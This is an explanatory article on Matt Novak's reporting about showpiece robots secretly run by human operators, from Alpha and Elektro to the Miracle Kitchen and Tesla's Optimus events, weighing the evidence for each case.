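# Matt Novak on robots with hidden human operators

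## Matt Novak and the showpiece robots of the 1930s

Matt Novak is an American journalist who writes about how people in earlier decades imagined the future, including the flying cars, jetpacks and mechanical servants they expected to own. He often writes about robots. He has collected cases in which newspapers exaggerated what a machine could do, or in which a person in a costume or out of sight did the machine's work. He uses these cases to judge present-day robot demonstrations, especially Tesla's. How useful an old case is for judging a new one depends on how each machine worked and where the human was.

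Novak started his blog, Paleofuture, in 2007 for a writing class at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee and expected to keep it up for a couple of months (*The Paleofuture Blog is moving!*). Smithsonian magazine took the blog on in 2011, according to his farewell post there, *The Paleofuture Blog Has Moved to Gizmodo*. In May 2013 he moved it to the technology site Gizmodo, where he became a full-time writer. Gizmodo laid him off in December 2022 (Ahmed, 2022, *Gizmodo senior writer Novak laid off*). In *Goodbye and Thank You From Matt Novak* (2023), he pointed readers to Paleofuture.com, which has his articles going back to 2007. He has since returned to Gizmodo as a tech reporter, according to his Bluesky profile.

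In his first post for Gizmodo, Novak said that most of his articles would draw on his personal collection of comic strips, magazines, press photographs, toy rayguns and letters from futurists. Whether an old prediction came true interests him only as a starting point. He wrote in *The Paleofuture Blog Is 7 Years Old Today* that he wants to know why people made it and what excited or frightened them at the time, because predictions reveal more about the people who make them than about the future. Newspaper clippings are good evidence for that question but weaker evidence of how a machine worked, because the reporters often did not know.

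An autonomous machine senses, decides and acts without a person directing the task as it happens, like a robot vacuum cleaner that finds its own way around a chair. A pre-programmed machine runs through a fixed sequence of actions, as a washing machine does once someone has chosen the cycle. Teleoperation is a person's control of a machine's movements from a distance in real time, as when a child drives a radio-controlled car. None of these is dishonest in itself, but using a hidden operator is. A hidden operator is a person who controls a machine while its exhibitor leads, or allows, the audience to believe that it acts alone.

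The two best-documented robots of the 1930s in Novak's collection are Alpha, from Britain, and Elektro, from the United States. Both were showpiece robots. Their makers built them for exhibition and publicity, and neither did any useful work.

### Alpha and the shooting of 1932

Alpha was a large metal figure that the British inventor Harry May put on show in 1932. That autumn, American newspapers carried a story about a demonstration in Brighton, which Novak retells in *Alpha the Robot Shoots His Inventor (1932)*. May placed a pistol in the seated robot's hand and crossed the room to set up a target. The robot stood without being ordered to, stepped forward and raised the gun. Women in the audience screamed, and May shouted at the machine to drop the weapon and sit down. It fired, and the bullet shattered bones in the hand May had raised to protect himself. The robot then went back to its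 chair. May supposedly said afterwards that he had always had a feeling Alpha would turn on him.

Novak corrected the story in *A Robot Has Shot Its Master* (2011), published in the magazine Slate. May did plan to have the robot, Alpha, fire a gun, but the gun went off by accident as he was placing it in Alpha's hand, and he got a minor burn.

The evidence for this version is weaker than the confident wording in Slate suggests. Novak said he found the tamer story in just one newspaper, and even that paper ran it under a headline about a robot shooting its maker. His post for Gizmodo describes a slightly different accident, in which May was loading a cartridge into a gun already attached to the robot. *Coming to America*, Novak's post on Alpha's visit to the United States, quotes another account from Time magazine of November 5, 1934. According to Time, the robot had once fired its pistol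 without warning and blasted the skin off May's arm from wrist to elbow, a far worse injury than a minor burn. Novak wrote that the Time article helps to clarify what happened, but he did not mention that it conflicts with what he had written for Slate. Time's reporter probably got the story from May, who was promoting Alpha and assured the magazine that it was now foolproof. It would be unwise to rely on either version for the details.

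Novak's larger point is better supported, including by the same Time article. Its reporter saw Alpha at Macy's in Manhattan, sitting on a dais with its feet bolted to the floor and wires running to massive control cabinets behind the stage. Perhaps May had altered the figure since 1932, but a machine of this kind could hardly have advanced on its inventor.

Novak attributes the story's wide newspaper coverage to the Great Depression. By 1933 nearly a quarter of American workers had no job, and "robot", a word that had entered English about a decade earlier, was a convenient name for whatever had taken their work. He points to the American Federation of Musicians, which in 1930 spent more than $500,000 on a campaign against recorded music in cinemas, with advertisements that showed menacing mechanical men. People who predicted a technological paradise in the same years, such as the president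 of the telephone company AT&T, tended to be well off. Novak concludes that predictions always reflect the times in which people make them.

The rule is plausible, and the musicians' campaign is good evidence that people connected robots with lost jobs, but it is less clear that this fear explains the Alpha story. Novak's main evidence is an editorial that ran in a small-town Louisiana paper on September 27, 1932, and that he reproduces in *Our Dread of Robots (1932)*. The editorial writer treated the shooting as fact and compared it with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. He wrote at some length about the horror of a body without a soul and about how machinery had changed everyone's daily life, but he did not mention unemployment. In Slate, Novak also quotes a column by Bruce Catton from an Ohio paper of the following day. The passage he quotes appears almost word for word in the Louisiana editorial,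 so the two papers were probably printing one syndicated text. A story could be printed many times because editors found it easy to reuse, so the number of printings is poor evidence of how many readers believed it.

Newspapers were already exaggerating what robots could do before the Depression began. In 1928 Roy Wensley, an engineer at the American electrical manufacturer Westinghouse, took a device for switching electrical substations by telephone, dressed it up as a man made of wallboard and named it Herbert Televox. Its main trick was to unveil a portrait of George Washington. Reporters wrote that it could manage an entire home by remote control, and Wensley worked hard to correct them, according to the historian Allison Marsh in *Elektro the Moto-Man Had the Biggest Brain at the 1939 World's Fair*. Hard times may well explain why the exaggerations changed from cheerful in 1928 to frightening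 in 1932.

Novak was also sceptical about Alpha's ordinary act, in which the robot raised its arms, fired its pistol and answered questions. May said publicly that set questions triggered 20 or 30 answers recorded on wax cylinders. In private, he told Time that a cathode-ray oscillograph, an instrument that traces electrical signals on a screen, responded to the rise and fall of pitch in a spoken phrase. Each pitch pattern closed a different circuit, which started a cylinder or a motor. Alpha could therefore answer "How many days in the week?" but not the same question in a different word order. To dispel suspicion of a hidden assistant, May took off the robot's breastplate and let the reporters look inside.

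Novak called the claim that Alpha responded to speech by itself "quite unlikely" but did not explain why. The robot historian David Buckley gives reasons in *Alpha* (2013). Pitch-based speech recognition was unreliable before desktop computers, yet Alpha responds to ordinary, uncoached talk in a Pathé newsreel. A photograph of Alpha's open chest appears to show two electric motors, one for each arm, with what are probably electromagnetic clutches to stop the arms from crashing down. Buckley concludes that Alpha was "almost certainly operated offstage by a hidden assistant", who switched the motors on and off and either spoke into a microphone or played the right cylinder recording.

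This is an inference from film and photographs, without testimony from anyone who worked the machine, but it is still the better explanation. May's display of the chest does little to rebut it, because the controls were in the cabinets behind the stage, where a person would have been hidden whether the breastplate was on or off. On Buckley's account, a hidden operator controlled Alpha remotely, and May's talk of oscillographs was part of the show.

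### Elektro, the Westinghouse "Moto-Man"

Elektro was a descendant of Televox. Westinghouse engineers at Mansfield, Ohio, built it for the 1939 New York World's Fair, using some parts lying around an appliance factory, including power cords from irons and wheels from vacuum cleaners. It stood seven feet tall, weighed 260 pounds and could perform 26 tricks, according to Radio-Craft (1939), a magazine for radio technicians. During the fair its operators gave a twenty-minute show every hour, according to Buckley, in *Westinghouse Elektro* (2008). The company never meant to sell it. GBH's *America's First Celebrity Robot Is Staging a Comeback* (2012) describes it as a showpiece, and Toton (2014), in *From Mechanical Men to Cybernetic Skin-Jobs*, explains that Elektro's commercial purpose was to promote Westinghouse, which sold dishwashers.

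A presenter stood on the stage beside Elektro and gave it orders through a telephone handset. The robot appeared to understand them, but its circuits registered only the rhythm of the syllables. Marsh cites C. Bruce Hardy, who toured with the robot in 1942 and 1943, as saying that the pattern was three syllables, a pause, one syllable, a pause, and two syllables. "Will you come / down / front please" would start the robot forward. The wording didn't matter as long as the rhythm was right, so "Tell us how / old / you are" and "Count your age / with / fingers" could set off the same trick.

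The best way to see how this worked is to follow one command through the machine. *Elektro*, a page on the robot-history site Cyberneticzoo, combines the technical text from Radio-Craft with a description of a filmed performance from 1939. In the film the presenter asks how many children a certain family had all at once, presumably a reference to the Dionne quintuplets of Ontario, and invites Elektro to show the answer on its fingers. The sequence then runs as follows:

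1. The presenter says into the handset: "Count them on / your / right hand."
2. A grid-glow tube, a gas-filled tube that works as an electrical switch, turns the sound into pulses.
3. The pulses produce flashes from a lamp in the robot's chest: three, then one, then two.
4. A photoelectric cell in the control unit, offstage, picks up the flashes and converts them into a weak current, which an amplifier strengthens.
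5. The current trips relays, which are switches worked by electromagnets. They close the circuit to a motor.
6. The motor turns a cam in the hand. Through a lever, the cam pulls a cable that bends the fingers one after another.
7. The presenter counts aloud with the handset lowered, "one, two, three, four", then raises it and says "five" into the mouthpiece. That single pulse stops the motor.

The presenter, not Elektro, did the arithmetic and stopped the robot's fingers at the right moment, in full view of the crowd. Otherwise the fingers would have kept bending.

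The surviving accounts differ on some details of the code. In the Radio-Craft version, one impulse readied the relays, two started a movement, three stopped it and four returned everything to rest. Hardy's three-one-two pattern may be the same scheme in use, with three impulses to stop the current movement, one to ready the next and two to start it. But the film shows a single word stopping the robot, where the Radio-Craft code required three, and Hardy remembered using the full three-one-two phrase to stop it.

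The code also carried too little information for the operator to choose freely among 26 tricks. The control unit stepped through the movements in a set order, and lights on its panel showed the operator which one came next. Extra pulses could skip ahead to a later movement, but Marsh writes that in practice the operators kept to a script.

Elektro's conversation also depended on timing. Its vocabulary of about 700 words was stored on phonograph records, played on eight turntables. The engineers left gaps in the recordings for the presenter's lines. When the presenter asked Elektro to tell its story, a record played "Who, me?", the presenter replied "Yes, you" during the gap, and the record continued with a joke. An electromagnet moved the robot's aluminum lips in time with the sound.

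Elektro rolled rather than walked in the usual sense. A motor drove four rubber rollers under each foot through chains and shafts. The left knee bent, the right leg dragged behind, and a track in the stage kept the robot on course. At the end of the track, the presenter turned it by hand on a turntable to face the audience.

The robot came closest to autonomy with its color trick. Two photoelectric cells sat behind its glass eye, one with a filter for red light and the other for green. When someone flashed a colored lamp at the eye, the matching cell started a record that played the word "red" or "green". The machine sensed the light and responded without a person choosing the response, though it had only two responses.

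Elektro was therefore largely pre-programmed, and a person in plain sight started and stopped each item. It had no one inside it, unlike the costumed robots that Novak also collects. The control unit was out of the audience's view, and Radio-Craft doesn't specify whether a second person watched its panel, but none of the accounts describes anyone secretly steering the limbs. Westinghouse was also fairly frank with technical readers. The Radio-Craft article explained the lamp, the relays and the records, and called Elektro "a dullard by comparison with any man". The presenter at the fair was less frank, announcing that Elektro was walking up to greet the crowd under its own power. Toton reports that many visitors remarked that it was just like a real man. Marsh objects to calling all this a mere publicity stunt, because the engineers were making an early attempt at a voice-activated machine.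 That objection is partly fair, since a voice did start the motors, although the circuits did not interpret the words.

Novak's writing on Elektro appears to consist of a two-sentence caption for some 1939 newspaper pictures, *Metal Man Comes to Life (1939)*. In it he writes that the robot could "supposedly" speak, tell colors apart, smoke a cigar and direct an orchestra. His doubt is reasonable for the speech, which was played from a record, but too sweeping for the colors and the smoking. Elektro's two cells did separate red light from green, and it smoked at every show using a small motor and a bellows. The operators had to clean the tar out of the tubes.

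## People in robot costumes and the hidden operator of the 1959 Miracle Kitchen

Elektro needed motors, rollers and a track in the floor to cross a stage. A person in a costume needs none of these, and exhibitors have often used one instead. In *Man or Machine? (1933)* (2009), Novak reproduced a story about one such robot from the Oakland Tribune of May 26, 1933. Judging from the picture, he wrote, "That's a dude with glass goggles on his eyes." He was glad the case was easy, because the hundreds of old articles he had read often described robots doing things that would have been very difficult even in 2009. But he did not explain what the exhibitor had claimed for the robot or what it was advertising, so the post is evidence that someone wore a costume, but not that the exhibitor committed fraud.

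Gizmodo collected five more cases in *5 Robots That Were Actually Just Humans in Costume* (2022) and called them all counterfeits. The evidence that anyone meant to deceive the public is much stronger for some than for others, and it is weakest for the Tin Man, a figure photographed outside a dance hall in Streatham, south London, on January 31, 1934. The onlookers seem puzzled, but the figure is obviously a man in a costume, and Gizmodo admits that little is known about the picture or what the "inventor" was promoting.

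The case for deception is strongest with Rupert, whom Albert Creuziger, supposedly a German inventor, exhibited at the Savoy hotel in London on January 12, 1938. According to Gizmodo, Rupert smoked, poured drinks, put on his hat and could take people for a drive, and the newspapers were convinced. Gizmodo identifies him as a man in make-up from the photograph, the stilted walk and the state of technology in 1938, when television was in its infancy. Elektro is a better comparison than television, because even a year later that robot could not walk freely, let alone drive a car.

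Creuziger also took steps to avoid being found out. According to an account quoted in *1938 – Rupert the Mechanical Man*, a page on Cyberneticzoo, he told people who asked to examine the robot that a replacement would take five or even ten years and cost $20,000, and that they must first promise in writing to pay for any damage. Their curiosity then faded. The account is a rough translation and Cyberneticzoo does not name its author, so the details may be unreliable. Neither site mentions a product, so Creuziger was presumably selling the act itself.

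The two robots from the 1960s were advertisements. "Roberta the robot" stood in the window of E.J. Korvette's department store in New York on May 17, 1965. She demonstrated the goods on sale while passers-by asked questions about them by telephone. Miss Honeywell promoted the computer company Honeywell at a trade exhibition in London in June 1968, and her "inventor" was the magician Mark Wilson.

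Gizmodo treats Roberta and Miss Honeywell as separate robots and dates Miss Honeywell a few years later, but they may have been the same act. According to *1968 – Miss Honeywell*, another Cyberneticzoo page, Wilson's robot was also called Roberta at a home furnishings show in San Francisco in March 1968. In an earlier post, *Miss Honeywell (1968)*, Novak reproduced an advertisement from the Oakland Tribune of October 9, 1966, that presented Miss Honeywell as a "housewife of tomorrow" who was "programmed to do all the cleaning". It also directed shoppers upstairs to enter a draw for electric knives.

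The London performance was a conjuring trick. In the newsreel, a man takes a headless robot body out of a cupboard, puts a circuit disc into its back, returns it to the cupboard and shuts the doors. He fits a head, plugs in a cable, opens the doors and flicks some switches, and the robot walks out among the crowd. Because the audience had just seen the body without a head, it seemed to have no room for a person. A performer presumably took the dummy's place while the doors were closed. Wilson later received a patent for producing "display illusions", which fits this explanation.

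Honeywell did not try very hard to hide that there was a person inside the robot. Its spokesman said he did not know whether the robot was "electronic or mechanical or human flesh", and one news article named an actor, Jeremy Sebastian, as the person inside. Novak thought the stunt "so transparent as to likely be harmless", though he wondered how many people had believed it. He is probably right about London, where the crowd at the stand was mostly scientists and engineers, but a shopper in Oakland who read that the robot was "programmed" had less reason to doubt it.

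Reporters sometimes mistake a person in a costume for a robot. Gizmodo's *Russian State TV Shows Off 'Robot' That's Actually a Man* describes a television report from a technology forum for children, in which the reporter said that Boris the robot had already learned to dance. Boris was a man in a suit that a company called Show Robots sells for about $3,770.

The last entry on Gizmodo's list has little in common with Rupert. In August 2021 Elon Musk, chief executive of the car manufacturer Tesla, announced that the company would build a humanoid robot. An unidentified person in a black-and-white bodysuit danced on stage, according to the University of Toronto. Musk did not pass the dancer off as a machine. He told the audience that the robot "will be real" and that for now "this robot doesn't work".

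*Elon Musk Unveils His Funniest Vaporware Yet* (Gizmodo, 2021) complained that companies announce imaginary products to get into the headlines and sell more of what they already make. That is a reasonable criticism of the event and of the news outlets that reported the height and weight of Tesla's robot as though it existed. But Gizmodo was too confident in writing that the robot would "probably never happen". Tesla showed an actual machine on September 30, 2022, although three engineers had to wheel it out, according to *Elon Meets His Match* (Bloomberg Businessweek, 2022).

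### The RCA/Whirlpool Miracle Kitchen

The robots in the Miracle Kitchen were real machines controlled by a hidden operator. The appliance manufacturer Whirlpool and the electronics company RCA created the kitchen to show what housework might become. It toured the United States in 1956, according to Whirlpool's company history. In the summer of 1959 it went to Moscow for the American National Exhibition, a six-week show of American life and consumer goods. The US government organized the exhibition as its half of an exchange, after a Soviet exhibition in New York. Novak wrote in a 2014 Gizmodo article that almost three million Soviet citizens visited.

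The housewife of the future was to run this kitchen from a "planning center", a desk with push-buttons and closed-circuit television. A 1957 Whirlpool brochure, reprinted in Rare Historical Photos' *The 1957 RCA Whirlpool Miracle Kitchen of the Future*, describes the routine. At the touch of a button, a floor cleaner comes out of its compartment and "scurries about" the room. After lunch, a self-propelled cart rolls to the table, takes the dirty dishes back to its compartment, and washes, dries and stores them. The refrigerator comes down to a convenient height at a wave of the housewife's hand.

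In the promotional film, the host also said that the battery-powered floor cleaner "controls itself by sensing an electrical path in the floor". She said that after it vacuumed, scrubbed and rinsed, it went back under its cabinet, emptied its waste and recharged. Novak quotes these lines in *Elon Musk's Robot Tricks Were Used on Soviets in the 1950s, Too* (2024), which compares the kitchen with Tesla's robots.

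Joe Maxwell gave Novak a different explanation by telephone. Maxwell, then in his eighties, had helped design the kitchen as a young man at Sundberg-Ferar, a Detroit design firm. He said that a person sat behind a two-way mirror, watched the room, and controlled the floor cleaner and the dishwasher by radio. The operator could also open the doors and lower the shelves.

Nothing in the kitchen therefore had to detect the demonstrator's gestures. When she waved her hand or pressed a button, someone who could see her made the right thing move. Maxwell's son Tom, a musician and writer, quotes his father in an article for INDY Week: "She couldn't make anything move by waving her hand." By this account, the kitchen, unlike Elektro, was remotely controlled by a hidden operator.

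Maxwell first told Novak that using a hidden operator was easier than putting in "all of those sensors all over the place" and making the machines respond to the buttons. He said it was done "for expediency more than it was for lack of technology". Then he corrected himself and said that the technology had been lacking too, since the computers of the time "were big boxes".

Both reasons are plausible, because some parts of the job were much harder than others. A machine can follow a wire without a computer, because alternating current in the wire produces a magnetic field that the machine can sense with suitable coils and steer along. Coordinating the cleaner with a moving dishwasher, a set of shelves and a demonstrator's gestures would have been far more difficult, but one person with a radio control could manage all of it.

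At least one engineer, Donald G. Moore, did design a control system. He applied in November 1957 for a patent on "perambulating kitchen appliances" and the means of controlling them, and received it in 1961. His diagram matches the kitchen's layout and includes a travelling dishwasher, according to *1957 – HECK and Robot Floor Cleaner*, a Cyberneticzoo page. The patent does not show that anyone built the system or got it to work in front of an audience. Tom Maxwell writes that the self-propelled machines "didn't work at all", presumably meaning that they did not work by themselves, since his father remembered someone moving them around.

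Joe Maxwell is the only source for the story of the mirror. His son Tom heard it from him, so Tom's article does not independently confirm it, although it does show that Maxwell told two people the same thing. Maxwell was recalling events from more than fifty years earlier, and Novak cites no operator, photograph or company document to support him. Still, his account is probably true, because he was proud of the kitchen and had no obvious reason to invent a trick that made it less impressive, and because he was specific about where the person sat and what the person controlled.

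It is less certain that the kitchen also had a hidden operator in Moscow. Neither Novak nor Tom Maxwell places Joe Maxwell at the exhibition. Tom dates the film to 1957, two years before the exhibition opened, and the kitchen seems to have changed in between. In *RCA-Whirlpool's 1959 Miracle Kitchen in Moscow*, a thread on a forum for enthusiasts of old appliances, a collector who writes as cadman suspects that Whirlpool put in an ordinary oven and refrigerator so that the demonstrators could bake. Maxwell may have been describing the kitchen as he knew it in Detroit or on its American tour. There was probably someone behind a mirror in Moscow as well, since Whirlpool had little reason to replace a person with sensors for a six-week fair abroad, but this is an inference that Novak presents as fact.

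Novak has also given two versions of what the Soviet visitors heard about the kitchen. In 2014 he wrote that Americans saw it as coming soon, but that in Moscow "it was presented as the American kitchen of today". A year later, in *The 1950s 'Miracle Kitchen' Of The Future Had Its Own Roomba*, he wrote that exhibitors had promoted it to the Soviets as a product that would soon be in shops.

The American publicity fits the later version better. In its brochure, Whirlpool called the Miracle Kitchen a "kitchen of tomorrow", and at the end of the film the host described it as "a laboratory of kitchen ideas for the future". A Washington Post headline from February 1959, which USPTO.report lists among the references for a later vacuum-cleaner patent, also used "Kitchen of Tomorrow". The caption to a press photograph from the same month, which Dwell reproduces, was about household chores "in the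 future".

All of that was written for Americans, however. The guides in Moscow spoke Russian and may not have all said the same thing. Dan Slobin, who worked there as a guide at 20, told Novak that visitors noticed the guides contradicting one another, because each gave a personal opinion. He was talking mainly about political questions, but the same could have happened with kitchens. Novak says the exhibitors adapted the film for live demonstrations in Moscow. Its host speaks in the present tense ("In this kitchen you can bake a cake in three minutes"), so a visitor who had never seen an American home could easily have taken this as a description of one.

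Whether the exhibitors presented the kitchen as today's or tomorrow's matters a good deal in judging whether they misrepresented how Americans lived, but much less in judging the use of a hidden operator. The host told her audience that the appliance steered itself. If Maxwell is right, that was false even if the appliance was a prototype, wherever the film was shown.

Novak suspects that American readers got a more cautious version of the kitchen than the Soviets did. Bob Lerner photographed the floor cleaner for Look magazine, but its July 1959 article left the picture out. Novak suggests that the magazine may have wanted to manage expectations at home, or may have found the picture too unbelievable to print. Neither explanation is convincing, because Look mentioned "a robot floor cleaner" in a caption that the photography site Shorpy reproduces, and Whirlpool had been advertising the device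 to Americans for two years. In November 1959, the magazine Mechanix Illustrated assured its readers that a whole household of such electronic servants was already working in RCA's laboratories.

Whirlpool was using the robots to sell its ordinary appliances, and the government was using them to promote American capitalism. The last part of Whirlpool's brochure listed products that customers could already buy, including a combined washer and dryer and the "electronic oven", a microwave oven that baked the three-minute cake. Mixing working products with staged effects made the staged ones harder to spot. Elsewhere in the exhibition, IBM's RAMAC 305 computer could answer more than 4,000 questions by printing a stored reply within 90 seconds, with no one behind a mirror. A visitor who had just watched it answer a question about the price of cigarettes could not easily tell that the floor cleaner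 had a hidden operator. Some visitors had doubts anyway, and one wrote in the visitors' book that the Miracle Kitchen was "very interesting but improbable".

Novak got several details wrong when he retold the story in 2024. He dated his conversation with Maxwell to 2015, but he had already quoted it in his 2014 article, part of which Longreads reprinted on July 30 of that year. He also wrote that the kitchen was what really impressed people, although in 2014 he had concluded that the cars impressed visitors most.

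He also wrongly identified the Miracle Kitchen as the scene of the "kitchen debate", the argument about living standards between Vice President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. Tom Maxwell places the debate in a lemon-yellow kitchen by General Electric, and Shorpy's *Miracle Kitchen* also places it in a different kitchen at the same exhibition. This mistake matters more than the others because it links the trick to the exhibition's most famous moment. When Nixon told Khrushchev that the kitchen in front of them was like those in Californian houses, he was not talking about the one with the robot floor cleaner.

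## Tesla's Optimus and remote control in robot demonstrations

Novak retold the story of the Miracle Kitchen in October 2024 because of a party Tesla had held near Los Angeles the night before. Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots had poured drinks and chatted with guests while hidden operators partly controlled them. Novak also covered two other Optimus episodes for Gizmodo: a January 2024 video in which the robot folds a shirt, and a December 2025 event in Miami at which one fell over. He treats all three as examples of the same trick, but nobody has confirmed what happened in Miami. Musk admitted that the robot had not folded the shirt autonomously, and a Tesla engineer admitted that people had helped at the party.

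### How a person controls a humanoid robot

To teleoperate a humanoid robot, a person usually wears a virtual-reality headset and uses sensor gloves, hand-held controllers or a motion-capture suit. Cameras on the robot send video to the headset, showing the operator roughly what is in front of the robot. Sensors track the operator's arms and hands many times a second. Because the robot's arms are not the same shape as the operator's, software has to calculate the joint angles that will bring the robot's hands into the matching position. Motors turn the joints to those angles, and the operator watches the result and corrects it. To make the robot pick up a cup, for example, the operator reaches toward the cup in the video and closes their fingers.

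Steven Novella (2024), who hosts a podcast on science and scepticism, concludes in *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* that nobody can teleoperate a robot's walking, because balance depends on constant small adjustments and an operator does not get the feedback needed to make them. He is right about balance, but a person can still choose where the robot goes, for example with a joystick, while software controls each step. The same robot can therefore walk autonomously while a person controls its arms.

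Operators also help to train robots. A computer records their movements along with the camera images, and a neural network learns to imitate the movements. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* that Tesla has trained Optimus using workers in motion-capture suits and headsets. heise's *We, Robots* reports that a Tesla video from 2023 shows how the control system works. Using operators is therefore a normal part of developing such a robot, and Novak objects to hiding them.

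Novak often points out that teleoperation is an old idea. In Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Beer-Pouring Optimus Robots Are Not Autonomous* (2024), he joked that it is "so cutting edge that it dates to the 1940s". The date is about right. The nickname "waldo" for remote-controlled arms comes from a 1942 story by the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, and by the end of the decade engineers at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, had built mechanical arms that copied a worker's hand movements on the far side of a radiation shield. Novak stresses the date because a robot that copies a person is not evidence of progress toward one that works alone. That is fair, although a free-standing robot with fingers nimble enough to fold a shirt is a considerable advance on the arms of the 1940s.

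### The shirt-folding video of January 2024

In the video, which Musk posted on X, Optimus takes a T-shirt out of a basket and folds it on a table. A gloved hand repeatedly appears in the lower right corner of the picture, moving in step with the robot's hand. An X user called TeslaLisa pointed out the glove within minutes. Musk added a clarification 23 minutes after his original post, according to New Atlas' *Busted*.

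"Optimus cannot yet do this autonomously," Musk wrote, but he said it certainly would, and without needing a fixed table and a box containing a single shirt. IoT World Today's *Tesla Humanoid Robot Optimus Folds Laundry in New Video* took this to mean that someone had operated the robot remotely. Musk's note did not mention an operator, and Gizmodo Australia found it unclear how Tesla had staged the video, but the glove makes it fairly clear that the robot was remotely operated.

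Viewers had some reason to assume that the robot was working alone, because Tesla had already announced that Optimus could sort objects autonomously. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, noted this when it reported the new video. Novak wrote that Musk had "fudged" the demonstration, and later called the video fake. But in the three Gizmodo articles where he discusses the video, he never mentions Musk's clarification. That is a serious omission, because Musk corrected the false impression in less than half an hour. New Atlas suggests that Musk did so only because someone had caught him. The order of events fits that explanation but does not prove it.

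### The Los Angeles party of October 2024

Tesla held its "We, Robot" event at the Warner Bros. studios in Burbank on October 10, 2024, mainly to present a prototype robotaxi. At the party afterwards, the Optimus robots danced, mixed drinks and played rock-paper-scissors with guests. Musk said at the event that Optimus would mow lawns, fetch groceries and look after children. According to Novak, Musk gave no sign that the robots were less than fully autonomous.

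Robert Scoble, a technology commentator, asked one of the robots how much of it was AI. A voice replied that it could not disclose how much, and when he pressed, it said "it might be some". Another robot told a guest, "Today, I'm assisted by a human." After speaking to a Tesla engineer, Scoble reported that AI was running the robots when they walked.

Novak thought the evasive answer to Scoble more or less settled the matter, because a robot that could deal with a crowd by itself would have bragged about it. This reasoning is weak because a company might want its robots to be discreet whoever was controlling them. Better evidence came within days. The Star's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024) cited people familiar with the event, who said that employees elsewhere had overseen many of the conversations and that the robots had walked using AI without external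 control. Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024) reported that Milan Kovac, the engineer who led the Optimus program, then wrote on X that "of course they were human assisted to some extent".

Christian Hubicki, a roboticist whom Novella interviewed, said that he and other roboticists could tell immediately from the robots' upper-body movements that people were controlling them. People also seemed to be speaking for the robots, because each robot had a different voice and answered without delay, with matching gestures.

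Kovac's "to some extent" is vague, but the accounts agree that software controlled the walking while people controlled much of the talking and arm movement. The dancing may have been pre-programmed, as robot dances often are. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Los Angeles Times report that Tesla may have used hidden operators because Musk asked for the robots at short notice.

### The Miracle Kitchen, Disney and what Tesla left out

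In his Gizmodo article the next day, Novak compared Tesla's operators with the one in the Miracle Kitchen. The exhibitors in Moscow used their machines to promote American capitalism, and Novak suggested that Tesla used its robots in Burbank to promote its prospects on Wall Street. He also cited Musk's record, including the costumed dancer of 2021 and the Loop, a transport system that was supposed to carry passengers in autonomous 16-seat vehicles at 150 miles per hour. Musk eventually delivered ordinary Teslas with human drivers, going 35 miles per hour through a tunnel under Las Vegas.

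The evidence of hidden operators is stronger for the Tesla party than for the kitchen, where Novak relies on Joe Maxwell's memory. But the kitchen's host told her audience that the floor cleaner controlled itself, whereas Novella writes that Tesla apparently never said its robots were fully autonomous and that none of the operators lied when a guest asked directly. TweakTown's *Elon Musk's Tesla humanoid Optimus robots weren't fully autonomous, humans piloted them* goes further, describing the operators as open with guests.

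Calling the answer Scoble got "open" is too generous. People who saw only the clips online could not ask, and one user there called the technology "years ahead of any competition". According to Quartz, even some financial analysts had not known that the robots had remote help, and they felt tricked. Tesla therefore did use hidden operators, although its silence was less serious than the false statement in the kitchen film.

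Novak does not object to entertainers hiding their operators. Walt Disney used a waldo-style device to animate the figures in the Carousel of Progress, an attraction at the 1964 New York World's Fair. Novak thinks Disney was not trying to trick anyone, because his purpose was to put on a show. He concedes that Musk also wanted a show, and even held it at a film studio, but faults him for not telling people up front that humans were helping the robots.

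The Carousel is an imperfect example because its performance was pre-programmed. Disney's engineers used the device to record movements, which the figures then replayed from tape. Disney also demonstrated the device on film, which supports Novak's point that Disney was not hiding it.

Novella draws the same distinction, accepting an illusion at Disney but not when a robotics company is demonstrating what its product can do. The distinction is sound because visitors to the Carousel wanted entertainment and cared little what moved the figures, while investors wanted to know how Tesla compared with its competitors in autonomous control. As Hubicki pointed out, the hidden operators made Optimus look years further along than it was.

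### The fall in Miami in December 2025

In December 2025, Tesla held an event in Miami called "The Future of Autonomy Visualized" to coincide with the Art Basel art fair. Optimus robots handed out bottled water at the event. In a five-second video posted on Reddit, one robot knocks over several bottles and raises both hands to its head. Its arms then drop heavily, one bursting a bottle, and the robot falls over backward.

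The gesture looks like someone taking off a headset. In Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Optimus Robot Collapses in a Hilariously Suspicious Way* (2025), Novak wrote that an operator had most likely done that before disconnecting. Electrek came to the same conclusion, and Popular Science also noted the resemblance. Notebookcheck reported that some viewers blamed a glitch, but found that explanation less convincing. Tesla did not respond to questions from Gizmodo or Fortune.

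Novak's explanation is probably right. The gesture of removing a headset serves no purpose for a robot that isn't wearing one, and Tesla had the equipment and a history of using operators at public events. The robot could instead have learned the gesture from recordings of operators, if some of them ended with a person taking off the headset. That is less likely, because engineers would normally cut such moments, but the video alone cannot rule it out.

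Musk had insisted two months earlier that a video of Optimus practising kung fu showed "AI, not tele-operated" movement. Novak was sceptical because a man in the background is holding a video game controller. But a person might use a controller just to start and stop the robot, as Elektro's presenter did with the telephone handset, rather than to steer every movement.

Novak ended the article by wondering how soon Musk could deliver humanoid robots to the public if Optimus "still can't hand out a bottle of water autonomously". The fall does not prove that it can't. Tesla may have used an operator because the event was crowded, which would make sense even for a robot that usually manages alone. Novella points out that a heavy robot can hurt someone just by falling over, so it has to be extremely reliable before it can work autonomously among people. A robot that successfully hands over nine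 bottles out of ten might be reliable enough for a laboratory but not for a crowded event.

A week after the Los Angeles party, Tesla released a video of Optimus finding its way to a charging dock, carrying a 24-pound tray of batteries and handing bottled drinks to employees, according to Quartz. Novella credits Tesla with labelling how it controlled the robot in the video, but adds that the setting was controlled and that nobody outside Tesla knows how many attempts it took. Quartz does not specify whether the robot handed over the drinks autonomously, so the video does not refute Novak.

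Novak could have made a stronger case from Musk's own forecasts. In January 2025, Musk was confident that several thousand Optimus robots would be doing useful things by the end of the year. A year later, Electrek (2026) reported, he said Tesla was not using them in its factories "in a material way".

### Did Musk's video lead rivals to write "no teleoperation"?

Novak believes that the shirt video did some good by accident. In Gizmodo's *Robot Makers Try to Reassure Public They’re Legit* (2024), he gave three examples of companies that had since assured viewers that their robots were autonomous:

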